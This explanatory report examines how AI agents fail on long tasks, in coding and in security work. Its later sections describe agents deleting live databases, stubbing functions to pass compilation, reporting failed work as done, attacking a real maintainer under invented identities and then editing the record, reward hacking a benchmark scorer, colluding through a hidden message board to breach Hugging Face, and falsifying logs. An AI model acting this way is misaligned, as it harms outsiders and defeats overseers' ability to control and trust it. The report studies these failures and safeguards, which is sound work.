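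Agents can also fail because they start with wrong assumptions. Khanal and colleagues found that GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of the shortest tasks and 25% of the longest before completing the first subtask. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. These increases seem to be better evidence of bad starts than of errors spreading from step to step, which is how the researchers interpret them. A run that never finishes its first subtask has had little time for errors to spread. Some of the increase may also occur because the first part of a long task is harder.

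Agents can also lose track of what they have learned. Khanal and colleagues' other scaffold tried to help by letting the agent save notes, which it inserted into every later prompt. No model did better on the two longer bands with notes. Partial credit fell by 0.14 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.13 for Mistral 24B, while six of the ten models lost 0.03 or less. Taking notes used up steps, and rereading them used up part of each run's limit of 120,000 input tokens (short pieces of text). Because of that limit, the extra reading may have done more harm than it would in ordinary use. The result is evidence against this particular design more than against memory in general.

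The same study tried to detect "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. It flagged a run when the variety of tool calls over five steps passed a threshold, which in practice means at least four different tools in five calls. Sensible work can involve that many tools, and an agent stuck calling one tool repeatedly goes undetected. DeepSeek V3 had the highest meltdown rate, 19% on the longest tasks, but was also among the most successful models on those tasks, so the measure may well be detecting varied work rather than meltdowns.

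The remaining cause is that agents don't always notice or repair their mistakes. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), examined 63 failed runs and found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked. Agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information. The sample was small and the models are old, but the result fits the later finding that agents often report failed work as complete.

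### Which remedies have measured effects

Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each. They estimate that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, which is its rate on the shortest tasks. They calculated this gain without testing it, and the calculation is wrong. If a long task consists of four short pieces and DeepSeek V3 gets one attempt at each, it completes all four only $0.929^4 \approx 74\%$ of the time, which is below the 79.8% measured without splitting.

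Splitting a task helps if something checks each piece and the agent can retry any that fail. With a perfect check and one independent retry, each piece would succeed 99.5% of the time and all four would succeed 98% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used this approach, but on a task with known steps.

Khanal and colleagues also suggest saving the agent's progress at a verified checkpoint and continuing with a fresh context when the agent seems to be melting down. They didn't test this either. The notes are the only change whose effect they measured, and that effect was neutral or harmful.

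Fresh attempts also help only if they don't all fail for the same reason. In Mehta's experiment, all five of GPT-5's fixes for some bugs were wrong. A good independent check would have caught those fixes, but another attempt probably would have failed too. The agent would have needed new information or a person's help.

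## Coding agents: working code, maintainable code and damage to live systems

Programming is easier to check independently than most other work. Software can run a program thousands of times with little effort, and programmers had ways of catching each other's mistakes long before agents arrived. Agents' code now goes through the same checks, so how far people can rely on it depends partly on what those checks miss.

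### Tests, review and staged release

An agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody must accept before it merges into the main copy of the code. Automated tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with those expected. A person or another model reviews the change and can ask for revisions. In a staged release, the team gives the new version to a small group of users first, so a fault affects few people and the team can go back to the old version.

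Tests miss errors that nobody thought to test for. Some can also reject correct solutions because, as OpenAI points out, developers wrote them to validate one specific change.

Reviewers can notice problems that no test covers, but AI reviewers still miss many of them. GitHub tested several AI review setups on 219 proposed changes to open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). At $3 per review, the best setup using one model caught 61.3% of critical bugs, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2%. Two reviewers that each caught 61.3% would together catch about 85% if they missed bugs independently. The two models had to share the budget, which probably explains some of the shortfall, but different companies' models also seem to miss many of the same bugs.

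One reason is that a reviewer often has to guess what the code is supposed to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 known logic bugs, which let a program run normally while breaking a rule it should follow. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them from the source code alone and 20 when the researchers also supplied the rule each bug broke, though knowing the rule must also have helped it decide where to look. The newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 from the code alone.

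Those scores overstate how often a single review would find a bug, because the researchers ran each method three times per bug and counted the bug as found if any run succeeded (pass@3). Newer models could also recall many of the older bugs from training. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recognised.

Staged release catches faults that appear only in real use, if they are common enough. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of missing it. A trial also can't detect code that works today but will be hard to change next year.

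### Changes that pass the tests but fail review

Benchmarks for coding agents mostly score code by tests alone. To see how much this matters, METR (2026) had four active maintainers from the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 agent-written fixes. Maintainers decide what goes into a project. The fixes were for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Of these fixes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to see whether the tests reject good fixes. This happened on only one of 27 issues.

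The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats that 68% as the best achievable score and divides the agents' acceptance rates by it, so an agent whose fixes maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent fixes that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the maintainers' score was 24 percentage points below the score from automated tests, or 35 points below without the adjustment.

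The adjustment is rather uncertain because the human rate of 68% comes from only 47 fixes. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Recalculating the average with those two values gives a gap of 16 to 30 points, which is substantial either way.

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some fixes had bugs or didn't solve the reported problem, and others broke unrelated code. Many worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more fixes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failed fixes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

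METR doesn't treat this as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. The fixes were also small (the human versions averaged 17 lines), and the newest model in the study is more than a year old. METR also found that maintainers' acceptance is improving more slowly than test scores, but this finding is weak because it loses statistical significance when the sample contains only models that were the leading ones at release.

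OpenAI called the benchmark increasingly contaminated in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), meaning that models may have seen its answers in training. Contamination is a good reason to distrust the scores, but it probably doesn't explain the gap, since a memorised human fix should satisfy a maintainer about as well as it satisfies the tests.

In ordinary work, reviewers can ask for changes. Microsoft reports a 67.9% success rate for 878 pull requests by its Copilot coding agent, compared with 87.1% for pull requests by its own staff. Engineers chose which jobs to give the agent and tended to pick narrower ones, so the 19-point difference isn't a clean comparison of skill. It does suggest that reviewers still reject agents' work more often than colleagues' work, even on jobs that engineers thought suitable for an agent.

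### Maintaining one program over many changes

A maintainer who rejects a working fix for its style is mostly worried about later changes. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this concern by having agents write programs from scratch and then extend their own code as the requirements grew. In one of the 36 problems, the agent builds a source-code search tool that at first only has to search Python files but later must handle other languages and more complicated patterns. An agent that designs every part of the first version around Python will have a lot to rewrite.

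The problems contain 196 checkpoints in total. At each one, the agent receives the new requirements and its existing code, but not the tests or any record of its earlier reasoning. Hidden tests then check the new features and everything from previous checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues also measure how the code is deteriorating. Their measure of "erosion" starts by giving each function $f$ a mass, based on its number of lines, $L(f)$, and its cyclomatic complexity, $C(f)$, which counts the independent paths through it:

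$$\text{mass}(f) = C(f)\sqrt{L(f)}, \qquad \text{erosion} = \frac{\text{mass of functions with } C(f) > 10}{\text{mass of all functions}}.$$

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 50%. Erosion rises when an agent keeps adding special cases to one big function instead of reorganising the code. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicated or wasteful.

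| Model | Passed all tests | Passed tests of new features | Passed core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |

None of the 15 models completed any problem from start to finish. The first column is a strict standard, because one unfixed early bug makes every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed the tests of new features at 28.1% of checkpoints, but at almost half of those checkpoints it failed a test carried over from an earlier one. The core tests, which cover only behaviour that the requirements state or show, are closer to what a casual user would notice.

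Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, and it deteriorated faster. Telling the agents to write clean code improved their initial code but didn't slow the decline. It also raised the cost of each checkpoint by 12% and lowered correctness by 2.3 points.

It is less clear that erosion causes the failures. Later checkpoints may simply be harder, and Kimi K2.6 passed the same number of checkpoints as GPT-5.4 even though Kimi's code was much messier. Researchers could settle this by tidying the code halfway through and comparing the agent's later results with and without the tidying. Three to eight checkpoints may also be too few for the mess to matter much, in which case the harm would appear only over months of real maintenance.

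Newer models may also do better. Claude Opus 5.5 failed only 26% of steps in the programming chains that Zeng and colleagues tested. But the two tests are too different to compare directly, and a lower failure rate doesn't show that the code is easier to maintain.

### Security flaws in generated code

Tests are especially bad at finding security flaws because they normally check that a program does what its users want, not whether it also allows things it shouldn't. For example, an online shop can process every order correctly and still show one customer's address to another.

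In Help Net Security's article on Copilot, Silviu Asandei, a security specialist at Sonar, names two familiar flaws in generated code: passwords or keys written directly into the code, and outdated versions of third-party components. Automated scanners can look for both, so they are among the easier flaws to catch.

Flaws that depend on how parts of a program interact are harder to catch. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one from a large project in which Claude wrote the code. Claude's code set another component to close a connection later, but released the memory that component still needed. The component would then have used the released memory and released it again, which can crash a program and is sometimes exploitable. The compiler did not flag the mistake. A second copy of Claude, which saw only the change and was told to assume it was wrong, caught it before the change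 was merged.

After that project had passed all its tests, the team ran 11 more rounds of AI security review and fixed the problems it found, though Sumner doesn't say how many. The team also tested the parts of the program that read files with random inputs, and about 100 billion runs led to around 15 more proposed fixes. Some of those bugs may already have been in the human-written original.

Examples like these can't establish whether agents write less secure code than people, because people's code also has many hidden flaws. Anthropic's logic-bug experiment found 316 additional bugs in older versions of four widely used projects, and 127 of them appeared to be new to the maintainers. A fair comparison would have agents and people write the same programs, then search both sets equally hard for flaws.

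### The Bun rewrite

The best evidence that agents can produce large amounts of dependable code comes from rewrites of existing programs. Bun, which runs and packages JavaScript, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory by hand, and the team kept finding crashes and memory leaks. Rust prevents many of these mistakes automatically. In May 2026, Sumner used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days.

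Sumner first talked with Claude for about three hours to produce a written guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. The agents tried the guide on three files before translating all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. At first none of the code worked. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. At one stage they were making code compile by replacing faulty functions with empty ones, and Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this.

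The number of failing test files then fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running and merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner thinks it would have taken three engineers about a year.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so the account isn't independent, but part of it is easy to check. In July, Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program on an ordinary computer and found the names of 563 Rust files, which is good evidence that Anthropic had already shipped the rewrite to its customers.

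The existing program helped the agents a great deal. They never had to decide what Bun should do, and a reviewer could compare each new file with its Zig original. The tests helped just as much. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, separately from the Zig code, so the same tests could run on both versions without translation. On Linux they made nearly 1.4 million checks. The agents could also see which tests failed and keep working, which the agents in *SlopCodeBench* could not, so the two results are compatible.

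Even so, by July 8, eight weeks after the merge, the team knew of 19 regressions, or things that worked before the rewrite and broke after it. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every version of a program, while Rust's `debug_assert!` removes it from release versions. One assertion contained code that a feature for reloading web pages needed, so the feature worked in developers' test versions but failed for users.

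Another regression came from a placeholder value that nobody replaced. It cut the maximum number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the new limit. Two AI reviewers per file and a million checks had missed the mistake, presumably because no test used that many files.

The team had fixed all 19 by the time Sumner wrote about them, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig release. By those counts, the rewrite clearly improved Bun, but the new version hadn't yet had its general release. Claude Code had used it since June 17, so a huge number of people had run it, but their use tested only the features that Claude Code needs.

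### Rewrites with weaker tests, and programs without a model

GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent was more cautious. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Stephen Toub drove most of the work, which moved more than 800,000 lines into production in about three and a half months and cost around $120,000 in AI use. Toub's team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite, so users were trying each new part while most of the old program was still in place. This would have made a fault much easier to trace than if the team had switched to the new program all at once.

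InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, which works out to an average of more than 6,000 lines each. Teammates reviewed the work, but nobody read all 800,000 lines (Jovanović, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, 2026). Confidence in the result has to come largely from tests and the releases.

Engineer's Codex argues that agents are well suited to rewriting software because the old program acts as a specification, but that they miss its hidden behaviour. Anthropic ran into this problem when it moved the core of its API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude, from Python to Rust. According to menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API*, Claude wrote a first version in about a week, and checking it took months. In April about 98% of the tests passed, but when engineers compared the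 old and new versions on real traffic, the two matched on only about a quarter of inputs.

One small difference affecting most requests could produce a figure that low, so the new version may have been better than the figure suggests. More worryingly, over a hundred checks in the translated tests had become weaker. Bun avoided this problem because its tests didn't need translating. If agents rewrite the tests along with the program, a 98% pass rate may be weak evidence that the program still works as it should.

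Some large projects have had no old program to copy. OpenAI describes a repository that began with no human-written code. Five months later it held about a million lines, and three engineers directing Codex had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* describes how seven people at Anthropic built a new system for storing the company's code, along with several related tools, and moved the whole company onto it in five months. A similar project at Google took a larger team more than four years, though the problem was harder.

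These projects are strong evidence that agents can do more than translation. Scion is in daily use, and a company would notice quickly if its code storage failed. But lines of code and pull requests measure output rather than quality, and both companies sell the agents they used. Five months is also a short time to judge whether such programs stay easy to maintain, which is the question *SlopCodeBench* raises.

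### Damage to live systems

A team can often withdraw or fix a release that contains a bug, but an agent that acts directly on a live system can do damage that no new version repairs. In the Replit deletion of July 2025, the model disobeyed its instructions. Because the deletion succeeded, the agent must also have had the access it needed.

The causes are easier to separate in the PocketOS deletion of April 2026. The model erred by working around a credentials problem instead of asking. The setup was also at fault, because the access token was too broad and the backups were kept on the same volume as the database.

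The chance of a permanent loss is roughly the chance that an agent attempts something destructive, multiplied by the chance that its access allows it and the chance that no usable backup survives. At PocketOS the last two chances were close to 100%. A narrower token or a separate backup would have removed most of the risk whichever model the company used, whereas a model half as likely to make the mistake would only have halved it. The model's behavior was still a problem, because an agent that responds to a credentials problem by looking for other access will find gaps in other setups too.

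The Bun project had a milder accident, in a development environment. About two minutes after Sumner set agents to work on all 1,448 files, one ran a Git command that sets aside unfinished changes, another ran the command that brings them back, and a third discarded unfinished changes. A programmer working alone might sensibly use any of these commands, but the agents shared one working folder, so they were interfering with each other's files. Giving each agent its own copy of the folder would have prevented this, but the copies wouldn't have fitted on the disk.

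The damage was trivial because the agents could translate the files again. Sumner banned the commands in the agents' instructions and divided the agents among four separate copies of the code, with 16 still sharing each copy. These measures worked well enough for Git. When the agents began running Bun's heavier tests, some of which start thousands of processes or write gigabytes to disk, Sumner decided that the job needed stronger isolation than instructions could provide and had the operating system limit memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

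## Cybersecurity agents: false alarms, missed flaws and actions outside the agreed limits

Companies also use agents to search software for vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker do something the owner did not allow. Almost all the code in a mature program is sound, so even a fairly accurate agent can raise many more false alarms than true ones. An agent that is good at this work can also break into computers, so it is very important that it attacks only systems it has permission to attack.

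### From search to repair

| Stage | What the agent does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Examines the code and reports suspected flaws | Missing a real flaw, or reporting sound code |
| Confirmation | Tries to trigger each suspected flaw in a copy of the program | Dismissing a real flaw, or "confirming" one that can't occur in real use |
| Severity rating | Estimates how much an attacker could do with the flaw | Ranking a serious flaw too low or a trivial one too high |
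| Repair | Changes the code | Leaving the flaw reachable by another route, or breaking something else |

Missed flaws are the hardest failures to count, because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. Researchers can count missed flaws only in tests where the flaws are already known, such as Anthropic's logic-bug experiment. Confirmation can remove a false alarm, but a flaw that the search misses never reaches the later stages.

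It is difficult to judge how severe a flaw is by looking at it alone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 only to selected organisations because of its hacking capabilities. Two of them, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, reported that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. A reviewer who rated those flaws separately would have given them all the lowest priority.

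The obvious way to check a repair is to retry the input that triggered the flaw, but a repair can block that input and still leave the flaw open to others. There is little public evidence on how well agents repair flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build attacks. The only one explicitly about defence tests whether a model can write rules for detecting attacks, not whether it can fix a flaw. The maintainers in METR's study often rejected ordinary bug fixes that had passed the tests, and security fixes are unlikely to do much better.

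### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 20 of which contain a real flaw. An agent flags 90% of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. It produces 18 true reports and about 200 false ones, so the share of its reports that are right is

$$\frac{18}{18+200} \approx 8\%.$$

Overall accuracy is a useless measure here. The agent judges 98% of all functions correctly, but an agent that never reported anything would judge about 99.8% correctly. The share of reports that are false also rises as the software improves. If earlier reviews had left only two flaws in the program, the same agent would still produce about 200 false reports, and fewer than 1% of its reports would be right.

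This changes a lot if the agent tries to trigger each suspected flaw and reports only the ones it confirms. Suppose it confirms 80% of the real flaws and mistakenly confirms 1% of the false alarms. The last row of the table shows an agent that can trigger only 40% of the real flaws.

| | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are right | Real flaws not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
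| Search only | 18 | 200 | 8% | 2 |
| Search and good confirmation | 14.4 | 2 | 88% | 5.6 |
| Search and weaker confirmation | 7.2 | 2 | 78% | 12.8 |

If a maintainer needs half an hour to check a report, finding each real flaw takes about six hours without confirmation and about 34 minutes with good confirmation. But the agent then leaves out nearly six real flaws instead of two. Between three and four of those are among about 200 unconfirmed reports, which would take 100 hours to check. A bank might think that worthwhile for its login system, but a volunteer probably wouldn't.

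Even the weaker confirmation removes most of the false alarms. Getting better at triggering flaws mainly lets the agent prove more real ones.

The result depends heavily on the 1% figure. If the agent mistakenly confirmed 10% of false alarms, only 42% of its reports would be right. Confirmation can go wrong because a crash shows that something in the program is broken but doesn't show that the report describes it correctly. CyberGym, a benchmark built from 1,507 past vulnerabilities, has a similar problem. Models are supposed to crash each program through a particular flaw, but Epoch AI notes that the prompt doesn't make this very clear, and that the best models cause crashes at least 95% of the time when they are allowed to use any flaw.

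### Mythos Preview's record

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies through Project Glasswing, a program for securing important software. Epoch AI finds that the model was clearly a large advance in exploiting known flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). It is unclear whether the model was also much better at finding flaws, partly because no benchmark for finding them in source code is still hard enough to distinguish the best models from one another.

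Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. The totals also leave out false reports and missed flaws, so they don't measure the model's accuracy.

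Epoch AI also cites no false-alarm rate from Mozilla or Palo Alto Networks. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reported that Mythos Preview found one real flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier AI tools had.

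One correct report in five is a better result than it sounds, because curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and false alarms easily outnumber real flaws when few flaws remain. If only two flaws were left among the 10,000 functions in the base-rate example, an agent would have to wrongly flag fewer than one sound function in a thousand for one in five of its reports to be correct. Five reports are too few to establish a rate, and the true share of correct reports could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

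Curl's maintainers thought the model raised few false alarms, and Cloudflare had a similar impression. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at building exploits, which lets it check whether a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain over earlier models probably lies mainly in fewer false alarms and better severity ratings.

Epoch AI also mentions a claim by the startup AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is a fair reason to doubt that finding flaws was new, but it doesn't show how often those models would also flag sound code. At a 2% false-alarm rate, they would still produce more false reports than a maintainer could check.

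It is hard to tell from one project whether the burden on open-source maintainers has eased in general. It has probably eased where the people who run the agent also confirm what it finds. But anyone can run a weaker model on a project and submit whatever it produces, and the maintainer then has to check it. Requiring a working demonstration with every report would shift much of that work back to the sender. More accurate reports also create work, because someone has to fix every real flaw, preferably before an attacker finds it.

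### A security test that reached real people

A maintainer was also affected by the most serious failure in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The agents had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the full extent of what the models could do.

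In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. It added that several cases came close to causing harm, because only human vigilance had stopped the agent and no technical barrier would have.

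Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the 17 actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its limits in one of 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, because one agent publicly left accounts and instructions for others working on the same task, and later agents found and used them. The 21% figure may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would start such actions on its own.

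AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. It had no live monitoring of the runs. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

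### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". It may have mistaken real people for characters in the exercise. If so, clearer evidence that they were real should have stopped it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI. They started from the moment just before the agent submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, a scaffold regularly replaces the agent's history with a short summary. The researchers inserted into that summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the agent continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

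After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits, so a simple misunderstanding can't explain its behaviour. Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models.

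Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary that explicitly said not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which they find concerning, though it had attacked every time without that section. The explicit prohibition worked far better than evidence from which the agent could have inferred that it should not attack. Similarly, stating the permissions in the prompt reduced overstepping in Qu and colleagues' experiments with coding agents. But a prohibition that fails about one time in eight is not enough on its own.

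The researchers call the underlying problem "motivated reasoning". When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found, from any model, favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, whereas random mistakes would presumably have gone both ways.

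Anthropic's separate analysis also found that Mythos 5 was unusual. It began the attack in 83% of runs replayed from a particular point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Both sets of replays start deep inside a run that was already going wrong, so they measure how readily a model continues to misbehave from that point, not how often it would reach it.

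To measure that more broadly, AISI built 100 simulated security challenges. In each, earlier attempts had failed and an outside party offered a tempting shortcut. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task and, when it didn't, the main explanation found in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted an attack on an outsider | Main reason when it held back |
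|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it predicted that the attack would fail, so a more skilled model with the same tendencies could do much worse.

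Several of these scores are hard to interpret because the models often suspected a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave better when it believes that real people are involved. The newer Claude models, by contrast, may have behaved well because they recognised much more often than Mythos 5 that somebody was testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

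### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents did more damage that same month, when hundreds of them targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining records.

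OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. Its creators estimate that this is impossible for about 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in an internal service for distributing software. About 1,200 agents eventually used the service this way, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

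The agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, which is a form of reward hacking. But they went well beyond the test and, according to OpenAI's technical report, gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's live systems, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents often recognised that this was outside their task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

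OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small minority found the message board. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on it during the attack joined in. A test that runs agents separately and counts failures would probably have missed this, because each agent's behaviour depended on what the others were doing. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability couldn't have reached the milestones that the agents reached together.

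OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving each other messages and reach the internet. An internal team notices both. |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that they don't need to stop it. |
| July 4–5 | Agents overload the software service. OpenAI finds that they have taken administrator control and takes the service offline. |
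| July 7–8 | Security tests resume. Within a day, agents find new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion. |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion. It stops the tests. |

OpenAI says its incident-response leaders didn't grasp the significance of the message board in early July. Its monitoring raised alerts, but people didn't act on them in time, and the victim disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

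The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, since Wijk and colleagues had well over 90% of the relevant records. The agents' motives are less certain. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. They found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them but couldn't rule it out. Some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions and did so in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only as small tests.

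About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual filters. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the behaviour, and Anthropic says much the same about the AISI test. Both claims are plausible, but those safeguards weren't running at the time.

According to Järviniemi and colleagues, one reason for caution is that an Anthropic monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident during the company's own testing, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. That was one of four incidents Anthropic found in its security evaluations, all in tests that an outside partner had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access and found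 no others as serious. Such incidents therefore appear to be rare, though the agent may have had no reason to overstep in many of those transcripts.

### Why the same skill helps and harms

An agent that can build a working attack can prove that a flaw is real, so better hacking skill makes its reports more accurate. It also makes the agent more likely to succeed if it attacks something it shouldn't. The expected damage is roughly the chance that the agent oversteps, times the chance that the attack works, times the harm it would do. If a new model's attacks are ten times as likely to work, it must overstep a tenth as often to keep the expected damage the same.

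More skilled agents may also be more likely to attack outsiders. Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly held back from such attacks because of practical obstacles, and a more skilled agent meets fewer of them. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this partly explains why Mythos 5 attacked more often than the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and why the attack rate rose with each more capable OpenAI model they tested.

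A security team can find more flaws by running an agent on the same program many times and keeping only the flaws it confirms. But each extra run also gives the agent another chance to act outside the agreed limits. If an agent does so in 1% of runs and the runs are independent, a team that runs it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one violation.

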